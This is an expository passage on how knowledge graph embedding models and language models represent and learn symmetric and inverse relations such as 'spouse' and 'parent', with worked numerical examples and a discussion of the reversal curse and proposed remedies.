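Cao, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Graph Embedding*, divide such a model into three components. The first is an embedding for every entity and relation. The second is a scoring function, which turns a triple's embeddings into a number that should be higher for true triples. The third is a training procedure, which adjusts the embeddings to raise the scores of recorded triples and lower those of false ones. Since a register doesn't list false triples, the procedure makes them up by replacing one person in a recorded triple at random, for example turning (Ada, spouse, Ben) into (Ada, spouse, Carl).

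The trained model can score any triple, and there are a million possible triples for 1,000 people and one relation. To answer "Who is Ada's spouse?", a program scores all the candidates and ranks them.

Some of the made-up triples are true. If the data contain (Ada, sibling, Ben) and (Ben, sibling, Cleo), replacing Cleo with Ada gives (Ben, sibling, Ada), which training treats as false because nobody recorded it. When people record a symmetric relation in only one direction, training can therefore push the network away from symmetry. This doesn't happen with the marriage register, because each married person appears in only one triple.

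### What each formula permits

In the formulas below, h, r and t are the embeddings of the first entity, the relation and the second entity.

TransE, from 2013, adds the relation's embedding to the first entity's and measures how far the result lies from the second entity:

score = −‖h + r − t‖

The best possible score is 0. In one dimension, suppose Ada is 2, Ben is 5 and "spouse" is 3. From Ada to Ben, 2 + 3 = 5, which scores 0. From Ben to Ada, 5 + 3 = 8, which misses Ada by 6 and scores −6. A perfect score in both directions requires h + r = t and t + r = h. Substituting the first equation into the second gives h + 2r = h, so r = 0 and h = t, and Ada and Ben share a single point. Any other relation then leads to the same point from both of them, so the model predicts the same parents and the same employer for each. Ada also scores 0 as her own spouse.

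DistMult multiplies the three embeddings entry by entry and adds up the products:

score = Σ rᵢhᵢtᵢ

Swapping h and t doesn't change the score, so the model treats every relation as symmetric. Let Ada be the vector (1, 2), Carl (3, 1) and "parent" (2, −1). The score for Ada as Carl's parent is 2·1·3 − 1·2·1 = 4, and the score for Carl as Ada's parent is 2·3·1 − 1·1·2 = 4.

ComplEx uses the same kind of product with complex numbers. A complex number a + bi has a real part a and an imaginary part b, where i² = −1, and its conjugate, written with a bar, is a − bi. The score is the real part of Σ rᵢhᵢt̄ᵢ. Let Ada be 1 + 2i and Ben 3 + i. Ada times the conjugate of Ben is 5 + 5i, and Ben times the conjugate of Ada is 5 − 5i, so reversing the triple only flips the sign of the imaginary part. A relation is therefore symmetric when all its numbers are real. If "spouse" is 2, for example, both directions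 score 10. A relation with the value −i scores 5 from Ada to Ben and −5 from Ben to Ada, which suits a one-way relation such as "parent".

In RotatE, which Sun, Deng and colleagues introduced in *RotatE* (2019), each entry of a relation's embedding is a rotation about the origin, and the score is again minus a distance:

score = −‖h ∘ r − t‖

Here ∘ means multiplying entry by entry, and every entry of r has length 1. If Ada is at 1 + 2i and "spouse" is a rotation by 180 degrees, Ben is at −1 − 2i. A second half-turn leads back to Ada, so both directions score 0 while the two people stay at different points. If "parent" is a quarter-turn, it takes Ada to Carl at −2 + i. Another quarter-turn takes Carl to −1 − 2i, which is about 4.5 away from Ada. A relation is symmetric when every entry of r rotates by 0 or 180 degrees. If every rotation is by 0, spouses collapse onto one point, as in TransE.

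RotatE avoids this collapse for couples but not for larger groups. A rotation takes Ada to only one point, so if Ben and Cleo are both her siblings, a perfect fit puts them at the same point. The same applies to Ben's siblings, Ada and Cleo, so all three end up together. Li and Yang (2022), in *STaR*, therefore rate RotatE low on relations that give an entity several partners. Sun and colleagues still report good results on many-to-many relations, with the right entity ranked in the top ten about 90% of the time. A good ranking only requires siblings to lie closer than other people do, which is possible without a perfect fit.

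The general bilinear score, hᵀMt, uses a table of numbers M for each relation and sums hᵢMᵢⱼtⱼ over every pair of entries. Reversing the triple has the same effect as replacing M with its transpose Mᵀ, which swaps rows and columns, so the relation is symmetric when M = Mᵀ. For example, let Ada be (1, 2), let Ben be (3, 1), and let M have rows (1, 2) and (2, 0). The score is 17 in both directions. If the lower-left 2 becomes 0, the score is 5 from Ada to Ben and 15 from Ben to Ada.

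Li and Yang describe several models as special cases. RESCAL allows any M, while DistMult allows only tables that are zero off the diagonal and so always equal their transposes. ComplEx builds M from two-by-two blocks, which are symmetric when their off-diagonal numbers are zero. With embeddings of 500 numbers, RESCAL needs 250,000 numbers per relation where DistMult needs 500. (Researchers have also found bilinear structure inside language models, which a later section describes.)

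### Representing, guaranteeing and learning a pattern

Saying that a model "handles symmetry" can mean that some choice of parameters makes a relation symmetric, that every choice does, or that training arrives at such a choice. Whether either of the first two claims is true can be determined from the model's formulas.

| Model | When a relation is symmetric | Does the form guarantee it? | Can the two directions differ? |
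|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | r = 0, which merges the partners | No | Yes |
| DistMult | Always | Yes, for every relation | No |
| ComplEx | r is real | Only if the designer fixes it | Yes |
| RotatE | Rotations by 0 or 180 degrees | Only if the designer fixes it | Yes |
| General bilinear | M = Mᵀ | Only if the designer fixes it | Yes |

A designer who knows which relations are symmetric can use ComplEx, fix the imaginary parts of the "spouse" embedding at zero and leave those of "parent" unconstrained. This is the closest equivalent in these models to declaring a symmetric property in OWL.

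Even then, the guarantee of symmetry applies to scores, not to the answers chosen from them. In DistMult, let "spouse" be (1, 1), Ada (2, 0), Ben (3, 3) and Cleo (0, 4). Ada and Ben score 6, Ada and Cleo 0, and Ben and Cleo 12. If nobody may be their own spouse, the best candidate for Ada is Ben, but the best candidate for Ben is Cleo. Training tends to correct this. When (Cleo, spouse, Ben) is generated as a false example and its score is lowered, the score of (Ben, spouse, Cleo) falls too, because the two scores are always equal. A symmetric model can therefore learn to answer reverse questions from a register that lists each marriage once. If the program instead accepts every triple above a fixed score, the accepted facts are symmetric, whether or not they are correct.

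In *Modelling Symbolic Knowledge using Neural Representations*, Schockaert and Gutiérrez-Basulto call a model fully expressive if, for any set of triples, some parameters put exactly those triples above a threshold. This means only that suitable parameters exist. TransE is not fully expressive, but many other models are if their embeddings are long enough.

Published tables differ on which patterns each model can represent. Sun and colleagues list DistMult as unable to model inverse relations, whereas Li and Yang list it as able to. They probably differ because DistMult can satisfy the formula for inversion by giving "parent" and "child" the same embedding. Each parent fact then comes with the correct child fact, but the model can't distinguish parents from children.

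### Whether training finds symmetry

Sun and colleagues trained RotatE on WN18, a set of facts about words from the lexical database WordNet, and examined the angles it learned. Each relation had 500 rotations, which started at random angles, and they did not label any relation as symmetric. After training, the rotations for the symmetric relation "similar_to" were at 0 or 180 degrees, while those for "hypernym", which links a word to a more general one, showed no such pattern.

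The RotatE paper's proof that the model can infer symmetry starts from a pair for which the relation holds in both directions. The clerk's register lists no marriage in both directions. Each of the 600 married people appears in only one entry, so any angle can fit all 300 entries, because the model only has to place each second spouse at that angle from the first. At 90 degrees, it would fit the whole register but get the reverse direction of every marriage wrong. RotatE can represent symmetry, but training on this register does not favor it.

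Most other evidence comes from benchmark scores. The usual measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer. A score of 1 means the right answer always comes first. On WN18RR, a version of WN18 without inverse relations but with many symmetric ones, Sun and colleagues report 0.226 for TransE, 0.43 for DistMult, 0.44 for ComplEx and 0.476 for RotatE. *A Comprehensive Study on Knowledge Graph Embedding over Relational Patterns* (2023) separates the results by pattern and also reports that TransE does considerably worse than six other models on WN18RR, where it cannot support the symmetric pattern.

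Overall scores can hide such differences. In the same study, TransE scores 0.33 on FB15k-237, a set of general facts, RotatE scores 0.333, and a later model, HAKE, scores 0.329, yet HAKE is slightly weaker across the individual patterns. In some comparisons, training matters as much as the formula. On WN18RR, Li and Yang list ComplEx at 0.457 to 0.488, depending on the penalty applied to its embeddings during training, and RESCAL at 0.496. RESCAL's form guarantees nothing about symmetry, but it beats RotatE on this benchmark, which is full of symmetric facts.

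Treating every relation as symmetric does surprisingly little harm on some data. On FB15k, the larger set from which FB15k-237 comes, DistMult scores 0.798 and RotatE 0.797. Sun and colleagues explain that most relations there link different types of entity. DistMult gives (Obama, nationality, USA) and (USA, nationality, Obama) the same score, but this does little harm because nobody needs to look up a country's nationality. WN18 consists almost entirely of words, so entity types don't help rule out reversed triples, and DistMult scores 0.797 against RotatE's 0.949. A family register is like WN18 in this respect, since both ends of "parent" are people. One-way relations are not rare either. *Pattern Over-Generalization of Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2026) counts 44 symmetric and 57 antisymmetric patterns in FB15k-237, using "antisymmetric" for what the first section called asymmetric.

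### Relations as regions

The rules that a scoring function has learned are hard to read from its numbers, but in a region-based model they can be read from the shapes and positions of regions. The model treats the two embeddings of a pair as the coordinates of one point and counts a relation as true when the point falls inside the relation's region. If the region for "spouse" lies inside the region for "relative", every spouse is a relative, and anyone can check this rule by comparing the boundaries. A relation is symmetric when swapping the two coordinates leaves its region unchanged.

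In *Capturing Knowledge Graphs and Rules with Octagon Embeddings*, Charpenay and Schockaert (2024) represent relations as octagons with horizontal, vertical and diagonal sides. It is easy to compute the intersection of two octagons, which corresponds to "and" in a rule, and their composition, which corresponds to following one relation and then another. Charpenay and Schockaert show that octagons can represent any knowledge graph and capture a nontrivial class of rule sets.

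The octagon shape also introduces unintended rules. Suppose Ada is at 2 and Ben at 5, so that a symmetric region for "spouse" contains the points (2, 5) and (5, 2). An octagon is convex, so it also contains their midpoint, (3.5, 3.5), and anyone with the embedding 3.5 is their own spouse. With more dimensions, this happens only to someone who is halfway between Ada and Ben in all of them. According to *Faithful Differentiable Reasoning with Reshuffled Region-based Embeddings* (2024), octagons can't capture some sets of rules without also capturing rules that the set doesn't entail. The paper also notes that in practice only the facts are given, so training has to find the rules as well as the regions.

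### Imposing a rule on any network

The designer of a larger network can't always choose a scoring function with known symmetries, but other methods can make the output symmetric regardless of what the network computes internally. Suppose a network f takes two people and outputs the probability that the first is the spouse of the second. It outputs 0.9 for (Ada, Ben) but 0.3 for (Ben, Ada).

The simplest device is a function that ignores the order of its arguments. For example, the program can run f both ways and take the average:

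g(x, y) = ½ [f(x, y) + f(y, x)]

Both directions now get 0.6, and they will agree for any parameters and any two people, including people who were not in the training data. The network has to run twice, and the shared score can still be wrong. Applying the same method to "parent" would change correct scores of 0.98 for Ada as Carl's parent and 0.02 for the reverse to 0.5 for both.

A gentler method adds a penalty for disagreement to the training loss:

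L + λ Σ [f(x, y) − f(y, x)]²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Schockaert and Gutiérrez-Basulto describe this kind of addition as the most typical way to give a network prior rules. It moves the network towards the rule without guaranteeing it. Suppose the data push one direction, p, towards 1 and the other, q, towards 0, so that the total for this pair is (1 − p)² + q² + λ(p − q)². The lowest total has p − q = 1/(1 + 2λ). With λ = 1 the two outputs are 0.67 and 0.33, and with λ = 10 they are 0.52 and 0.48, so the gap shrinks but never closes. If the pair are siblings whose reverse fact training wrongly treats as false, the rule remains slightly violated. If the relation is "parent", the penalty has nearly erased a true difference, although the correct direction still scores higher, which averaging would not have preserved. The penalty also covers only the pairs that training checks,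 and a network that answers 0 to everything incurs none.

*Striking a Balance* (2022) tests such a penalty on the language model BERT. The penalty compares the model's outputs for the two possible orders of a pair of sentences. Outputs became more consistent on three tasks in which the order should not matter. As expected, performance fell on two tasks in which it does matter, QNLI (judging whether a sentence answers a question) and RTE (judging whether one sentence follows from another). For tasks in which swapping the inputs should reverse the answer, the paper suggests a different penalty, which requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. That would suit "Which sentence comes first?" but not "parent", since two strangers are not each other's parents in either direction.

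An output layer can instead rule out violations. Ada and Ben have four possible outcomes, since each direction of the marriage can be true or false, and symmetry allows only "both" and "neither". If the network's outputs of 0.9 and 0.3 are treated as independent, "both" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and "neither" has 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The layer drops the other two outcomes and rescales these to add up to 1, which raises "both" to 0.79. Its output satisfies the rule whatever the network's parameters are. If the layer were applied to "parent", which is not symmetric, with outputs of 0.98 and 0.02, it would discard the correct outcome, which had a probability of 0.96, and give "both" and "neither" a probability of 0.5 each.

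Enforcing symmetry with such a layer takes little computation because the layer can treat each pair of people separately. Transitivity connects the pairs, so the layer would have to consider combinations of facts about many people at once. The layer also needs outputs that represent particular facts, and a chatbot's next word usually doesn't represent one.

Like a knowledge base, all these devices depend on someone listing the symmetric relations correctly, but mistakes are harder to undo in a network. When an engineer withdraws a false axiom from a knowledge base, the system can delete the facts derived from it. If a network was trained with "brother" as a symmetric relation, its parameters have adapted to the mistake, and removing the constraint leaves them unchanged until someone retrains the network.

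### When a network encodes a knowledge base

It remains to say what it would mean for a network to hold exactly the symmetry axiom. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation*, offer a general definition. It compares the interpretations that satisfy a knowledge base L, which form the set M_L, with those that a network N stands for. To find the latter, let the network run and collect the states that it settles into or keeps returning to. Call this set X_inf. An encoding function i translates each state into a set of interpretations, and an aggregation function Agg, in practice union or intersection, combines them:

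M_N = Agg({i(x) : x ∈ X_inf})

The network is a neural model of L if M_N is a nonempty subset of M_L. It is a semantic encoding of L if, in addition, for every set of statements L′, L entails L′ exactly when M_N is a subset of M_L′.

Their worked example is a network for "A if and only if B". If A means that Ada is Ben's spouse and B means that Ben is Ada's spouse, this is the symmetry axiom applied to one pair. The network has two units, which take the value 1 for true and 0 for false. Each unit starts from a fixed input of 2, subtracts 1 if it is on, and subtracts 1.5 if the other unit is on. Its next value is 1 if the result is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Both units update at the same time.

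| State (A, B) | Input to A | Input to B | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | −0.5 | −0.5 | (0, 0) |

From any starting state, the network ends up alternating between (1, 1) and (0, 0). These are the two situations that the axiom allows, and their union is M_L, so the network is a semantic encoding. A network that always settled at (0, 0) would be a neural model of the axiom but not an encoding of it, because it would also support the conclusion that Ada and Ben are not married, which the axiom doesn't entail.

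The two-unit network encodes the rule, but fixing A at 1 doesn't make B settle at 1. If someone fixes A to enter the fact that Ada is Ben's spouse, the input to B is 0.5 when B is off and −0.5 when B is on, so B switches on and off forever. This is consistent with the definition, because the axiom together with the fact A is a different knowledge base and needs a different network. Two unconnected units with a fixed input of 1 would work, because they always settle at (1, 1).

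Whether a network encodes a knowledge base depends on the encoding function. If any function is allowed, a network with a single stable state encodes every knowledge base, because we can declare that the state stands for M_L. Odense and d'Avila Garcez therefore consider restricted kinds of function. The most common kind gives each possible fact its own unit. The register lists 1,000 people, and any two of them could be a couple, so covering every pair would take 499,500 copies of the two-unit network. Each newcomer would require another copy for every person already listed, so no finite network of this kind can cover an unlimited population.

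They also allow a distributed encoding, in which some units specify a fact and others give its truth value, so the same connections can serve every fact. An embedding model with a threshold works this way, taking two people's embeddings as input and outputting "true" or "false". If its scoring function ignores order, it is a neural model of the symmetry axiom whatever its parameters. A 301st couple would need no new connections, but training would still have to find embeddings for the two people before the model's output for them was useful.

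## Teaching a language model that a relation runs both ways

A language model predicts the next word instead of scoring triples, so a designer can't make "spouse" symmetric by choosing a suitable scoring function. Trainers mainly control the model's training text, so it has to learn symmetry from sentences. Experiments since 2020 have found two opposite failures. Some models reversed every relation, including those that hold in only one direction. Others learned a fact but could retrieve it only when given the entity that the training sentence named first.

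### A model that reversed everything

Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, trained the language model BERT from scratch on invented facts. BERT learns by predicting hidden tokens from the text on both sides. The facts were triples of meaningless strings, with 5,000 entities and 500 relations. Half the relations were symmetric, so the data gave their facts in both directions, and the other half linked entities at random. The researchers held back a tenth of the reversed facts from training and tested whether BERT could complete them.

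BERT completed 98.40% of them correctly. The prompt didn't contain the original facts, so BERT had to rely on what its parameters stored. But it reversed the random relations too. When the researchers swapped the two entities in one of these facts and hid the last one, BERT filled in the original subject almost 100% of the time. A model that did this with family relations would learn that Ada is a parent of Carl and then complete "Carl is a parent of" with "Ada".

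Kassner and colleagues point out that this first test was unfair because nothing in the data suggested that any relation was not symmetric. They added relations whose facts formed chains, as when Ada is a parent of Carl and Carl is a parent of Eve. BERT memorised the chains it saw in training but got only 14.85% of the held-out ones right. Kassner and colleagues conclude that it still treated most of these relations as symmetric. Memorising the counterexamples was enough to reduce the training loss, so training did little to make BERT learn which relations were one-way.

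The same overgeneralisation occurred with inverse relations. Given that Ada is a parent of Carl, a model with this problem correctly concludes that Carl is a child of Ada, but may also conclude that Carl is a parent of Ada. BERT scored 87.21% on held-out inverse facts, but 17% when the data included evidence that the relations were not symmetric.

Kassner and colleagues caution that much larger training sets, with millions of examples of each relation, might give different results. The large version of BERT, trained on ordinary text, partly treated "shares borders with" as symmetric but failed on other symmetric relations.

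### Facts that a model can find from only one end

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that language models trained on a fact in one direction often fail to learn it in the other, a failure they named the reversal curse. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama models, which predict text from left to right, on sentences about invented people. These sentences typically gave a name and then a description, such as the composer of an imaginary piece of music. When given the description, the models could not name the person, and the right name was no more probable than a random one. GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

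The experiment with invented people is better evidence than the one with celebrities, because the experimenters knew exactly which sentences about them the models had learned. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training text named each celebrity's mother, or in which order. Text about a celebrity's mother usually names the celebrity first, so the gap fits the reversal curse, but the celebrity experiment couldn't rule out other causes.

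Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. They used 120 invented names and fine-tuned the model on both orders for some people and only one order for others. They also trained it to output random names from the list, so that it wouldn't fail just because it had never output them. The fine-tuned model still could not produce a name from a description if it had seen that person only with the name first, even when it was given 16 tries.

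The same model did much better when the researchers put all the training sentences in the prompt. A 2025 study by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues also examines this difference between facts in the prompt and facts learned in training. If the prompt contains the sentence "Ada's spouse is Ben" and a question about who Ben's spouse is, the model's attention layers can retrieve "Ada" from the sentence. If the sentence appeared only in training, the model has only the resulting changes to its parameters. A correct answer about a marriage in the prompt therefore doesn't show that the model can answer the same question about a marriage it learned in training.

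### Why all the wives tie

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, analysed the problem in a very small language model, with a single attention layer. Its input is a person and a relation, such as "Ada" and "husband", and its output should be "Ben". They make several assumptions:

- Each person has a separate embedding that shares nothing with anyone else's.
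- The model pays equal attention to the person and the relation.
- Everyone has exactly one partner, and the wives and husbands form separate groups.
- The embedding of "wife" is the exact negative of the embedding of "husband".

The trainable part of the model then amounts to one table of weights, with a row for each possible answer and a column for each input. To answer "Who is Ada's husband?", the model adds Ada's column to the "husband" column and picks the row with the highest total. To answer "Who is Ben's wife?", it subtracts the "husband" column from Ben's column.

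Many tables would answer all the forward questions correctly. An earlier theorem, from 2025, describes which of them gradient descent approaches if training takes small steps and the loss gets low enough. Training moves towards the direction of a table with the smallest nuclear norm among those that score every right answer at least 1 above every wrong one. The nuclear norm is the sum of the strengths of the separate patterns that make up a table, so training favours tables built from few, weak patterns. Ma and colleagues also assume that only one table has the smallest norm.

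Suppose there are two couples, Ada and Ben, and Cleo and Dan, and training contains only "Ada's husband is Ben" and "Cleo's husband is Dan". Solving the problem for this case gives the following table, multiplied by 12 to avoid fractions:

| Answer | Ada | Cleo | Ben | Dan | "husband" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Cleo | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Ben | 7 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
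| Dan | −5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

For Ada's husband, Ben scores 7 + 2 = 9 and everyone else scores −3. For Ben's wife, Ada and Cleo both score 0 − (−2) = 2, and the two men score −2. These scores correctly rank the women above the men, but they don't show which woman is married to Ben. Ben and Dan appeared in training only as answers, so the loss never depended on their columns, which stayed at zero. In a register of 300 couples, all 300 wives would tie.

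### Breaking the tie

Ma and colleagues break the tie by adding an "identity bridge", a set of statements that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Ada is Ada" and "The name of Ben is Ben". In their model, the relation "name" has an embedding of zero, because going from a wife to her husband and back leads to the wife again. The answer to "What is the name of Ben?" therefore depends only on Ben's column, where Ben must now rank first.

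This doesn't yet explain why Ada should come ahead of Cleo. The explanation lies in four numbers that measure how strongly a person's column favours the right couple over the wrong one. Arrange them in a two-by-two table:

| | Wife as input | Husband as input |
|---|---|---|
| Wife as answer | f | g |
| Husband as answer | l | m |

The forward facts require l to be at least 1. The number g determines the answers to reverse questions, but training never sets it directly. Without the identity statements, f and m are 0, and the table's norm is 1 if g is 0 but 2 if g is 1, so training leaves g at 0. The identity statements require f and m to be at least 1 as well. If l, f and m are all 1, the norm is about 2.24 when g is 0 but only 2 when g is 1. With g at 1, the table is a single pattern in which each person calls up both members of their own couple.

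Other parts of the full table pull g down somewhat, and for two couples it ends up at about 0.44. That is enough to separate the wives:

| Answer | Ben's column | "husband" column | Score for Ben's wife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | −0.14 | −1 | 0.86 |
| Cleo | −0.58 | −1 | 0.42 |
| Ben | 0.86 | 1 | −0.14 |
| Dan | −0.14 | 1 | −1.14 |

Ma and colleagues prove that the model scores the right answer highest for any set of two or more pairs. When they trained such a model on ten pairs, it answered all the reverse questions correctly if the training data included the identity statements, but did no better than before training if it didn't.

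The proof assumes that the embeddings of "wife" and "husband" are opposites, so it explains how a model can use that relationship but not how the model learns it. The proof also doesn't cover "spouse". A symmetric relation is its own inverse, so its embedding would have to equal its own negative, and only zero does. "Ada's spouse" and "Ada's name" would then be the same question, even though their answers differ. TransE, discussed in the previous section, has a similar difficulty.

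The recipe needed changes to work on a real language model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on 100 randomly matched pairs of names. With the plain form, "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to answer reverse questions. They then combined "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" with "The name of Bob is Bob" and six repetitions of "The name of Alice's husband is Bob". With this data, the model answered about 50% of reverse questions correctly, both for husbands and wives and for parents and children, compared with almost none when it was trained on forward facts alone.

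Most of the other answers can't be put down to bad luck in a tie. The model also learned a shortcut, which was to copy the name from the question and answer that Bob's wife is Bob. It picked up this shortcut within a few training steps, long before it could answer reverse questions, and the two habits then competed. The length of names mattered too. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were numbers that took up one token each, but 10% when names took up three. (It also depended on weight decay, a training setting that a later section discusses.)

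The reworded sentence contains more information than "The name of Alice is Alice". It trains the model to give Alice as the answer to a question about a wife, and whoever writes it has to know that "wife" is the inverse of "husband". That person could just as well write "Bob's wife is Alice", so the experiment is more useful for understanding the reversal curse than for saving work. It shows that a left-to-right model can connect the two directions without being trained on a direct statement of the reverse fact.

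### Models that fill in blanks in any order

A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order rather than left to right. Like BERT, it trains on text with random tokens hidden. Several groups have found that the reversal curse affects such models much less, and the usual explanation is that they learn from context on both sides.

That explanation is incomplete, according to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026). Hiding the first name in "Ada is married to Ben" teaches the model to predict Ada when Ben is to the right of the blank. In the reverse question, "Ben is married to ___", Ben is to the left. The model never saw that arrangement in training, so something must transfer what it learned from the first arrangement to the second.

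In a model with one attention layer, Jeon and colleagues trace the transfer to a product of two numbers:

contribution of Ben to Ada's score = α · Y

Here Y measures how strongly the token "Ben" supports the answer "Ada", and α is the share of the blank's attention that goes to "Ben". Many current models encode only the distance between tokens, which affects α but not Y, so both arrangements use the same Y. Suppose training raises Y by 3, and α is 50% in the forward sentence but only 20% in the reverse question. Ada's score then rises by 1.5 in the forward sentence and by 0.6 in the reverse question.

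The researchers prove that training on the forward sentence increases Y, and that a small enough training step on Y alone makes the correct reverse answer more likely. The attention part of the proof requires a statistical assumption about the model's internal vectors, which they describe as an idealisation. A left-to-right model lacks this link between the forward sentence and the reverse answer. It predicts "Ada" before it has read "Ben", so training on the sentence can only strengthen the support that "Ada" gives to "Ben", which is a different number from Y.

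To test this, Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on sequences that contained a lowercase letter and, later, its capital. They then put the capital first and had the models predict the lowercase letter after it. The diffusion model got 34% to 56% right, depending on sequence length, and the left-to-right model got 0%. Both were at least 96% accurate in the trained order. Reverse accuracy also varied greatly with how the model encoded position. In ten-token sequences, it was 11.5% with absolute positions, 43.1% with RoPE (the most common relative encoding), and 99.8% with ALiBi (a simpler relative encoding). The theory predicts this, because with absolute positions the stored support depends on the token's position.

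Full-size models behave similarly. When the researchers fine-tuned LLaDA, a large diffusion model, on parent and child facts stated in one order, the correct reverse answers steadily became more probable, though they remained less probable than the forward ones.

The shared number could also cause errors. In the one-layer model, "Ben" supports "Ada" by the same amount, Y, whatever the sentence is about, so learning that Ada is Ben's wife would also raise her score as Ben's employer. Jeon and colleagues leave open how a model learns which relations are inverses and when reusing stored support leads to false reversals. BERT, which was also trained to fill in blanks, made many such false reversals, even though its training data included 250 relations in both directions.

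### Learning the rule from many families

The left-to-right models discussed so far had few examples from which to learn a rule. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether many examples would teach such models a rule, by training small ones from scratch on data about invented families.

Each training family had three people. Two of them had an inverse relation, such as father and son or husband and wife, and two had a symmetric one (friend, brother or spouse). "Brother" is always symmetric in this data, though not always in real families. The data stated both relations in both directions and gave each person a job. Names had three parts, each drawn from a list of 100, which allows a million combinations. For each family, the program wrote several paragraphs with different wording and sentence order.

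The training text also included 500 evaluation families, with each relation stated in only one direction. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about the training families only, and tested them on two kinds of question. The first kind asked for the missing facts about the evaluation families, which the models had to infer from what they had memorised. The second kind stated a fact about completely new people in the prompt and asked the models to complete the reverse, as in "A is the father of B. B is the son of ___".

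Accuracy on new people rose abruptly as the number of training families grew. With ten wordings per family and a 12-layer model, it was close to 0% at 2,000 families. At 5,000 it was 18% for inverse relations and 34% for symmetric ones, and at 10,000 it was 95% and 97%. When the task was a question instead of an unfinished sentence, accuracy jumped only after 20,000 families and reached about 85%. Models with just two layers eventually completed about 85% of the sentences correctly, but a one-layer model completed only about 10%.

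Varied wording mattered as well. With 10,000 families, accuracy on new people rose steadily with the number of paragraphs per family:

| Paragraphs per family | Inverse relations | Symmetric relations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.50% | 18.67% |
| 3 | 30.22% | 52.00% |
| 5 | 66.61% | 89.56% |
| 10 | 95.00% | 97.00% |

Varying the wording did not make up for having too few families. With 2,000 families, accuracy stayed at 0% even when the researchers wrote 100 paragraphs for each.

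For the memorised people, accuracy instead fell as the number of training families grew. The models inferred over 95% of the missing facts about the evaluation families with 2,000 training families, but less than 5% with 200,000. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, because the models had many more names to memorise, and adding layers did raise the scores. The evaluation families' share of all the families also fell, from a fifth to about 0.25%. A model that reliably reverses facts about new people can therefore still fail on people in its training data because it has not retained the facts about them.

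Two further experiments suggest that the jump isn't specific to this setup. GPT-2, already trained on ordinary text, completed 6% to 8% of the reversals before any extra training. Its accuracy stayed below 40% with up to 30,000 families and reached about 99% with 50,000. Learning the rule that a father's father is a grandfather took more data, with accuracy near 0% at 50,000 families and 47.6% at 100,000.

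However, a model can pass the tests on new people without using the relation. The prompt names two people and the unfinished sentence repeats one of them, so the model only has to supply the other name. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this kind of shortcut. The tests also included no question for which swapping the names gives a wrong answer, so a model that always swaps them would never make a mistake. Kassner and colleagues found BERT's errors only because they asked about relations that should not be reversed. Most of the results also come from single training runs.

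### Word order or missing meaning

A model that has learned "A is the father of B" may fail to answer a question about it for either of two reasons. It may not have learned how "father" and "son" are connected, or it may know the connection but be unable to recall A when given B. Zhu and colleagues separate these explanations by varying the order in which a question mentions the people.

The difference is easiest to see with "spouse". Suppose the training text says "Ada is the spouse of Ben" and nothing else about the couple. Four questions are possible:

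| Question | Answer | Needs symmetry? | Same order as the sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada is the spouse of whom? | Ben | No | Yes |
| Who is the spouse of Ada? | Ben | Yes | Yes |
| Who is the spouse of Ben? | Ada | No | No |
| Ben is the spouse of whom? | Ada | Yes | No |

If the models lacked the symmetry rule, they should fail on the questions that need it, whereas if word order is the obstacle, they should fail when the question names Ben and asks for Ada. The results fit the second explanation, since accuracy was far lower when the question reversed the order of the sentence, whether or not it required an inference. The models could often infer a fact the text never stated (second row) but failed to recall one it did state (third row).

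In each order, the models also scored about the same on symmetric relations as on inverse ones, even though a symmetric relation uses the same word in both directions, so a model can't fail on it by not knowing which word is the inverse. The text stated some jobs as "chef is the job of A" and others as "A works as a chef", and the models answered questions about jobs equally well in both orders. A diffusion model trained on the same families also did about equally well in both orders, averaging 4% better in the reverse one.

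Together, these results are good evidence that word order causes the failures in this setting. They also fit the analysis of the one-layer model, where Ben's column stays empty because his name is never an input in training. The evidence that the models learn what relations mean is weaker, because a model that simply swapped the names would never have been wrong in the tests on new people. Zhu and colleagues did not test GPT-2 for differences between the two orders, so it is unclear whether the explanation holds for models trained on ordinary text.

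In the example of the clerk's register, a left-to-right model could therefore learn from thousands of other couples that marriage is symmetric and still be unable to identify Ben's spouse, if the only sentence about his marriage starts with Ada's name.

### Comparing the remedies

The most direct remedy is to add the missing sentences to the training data. A trainer who has the register as a knowledge base can run the reasoner to obtain all 600 triples and turn each into text. Olga Golovneva and colleagues instead trained models on text in both forward and reversed order. Lampinen and colleagues gave a model the whole training set in its prompt, had it write further statements that followed from it, and used those statements as training data. This avoids listing the relations by hand, but the quality of the result depends on the model's inferences.

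All these methods have to process every fact. Chaudhry and colleagues compared them with other remedies on a set of invented categories, using statements of the form "dogs are a type of mammal" and questions that required the reverse, "mammals include dogs". Extra training data helped on the categories it covered, probably because it contained some of the test questions. It did no better than ordinary fine-tuning on a second set of categories, for which the researchers had generated no extra data. Careless reversal also creates false training data. The correct reverse of "Ada is a parent of Carl" is "Carl is a child of Ada", but a program that only swaps the names will teach the model that Carl is Ada's parent.

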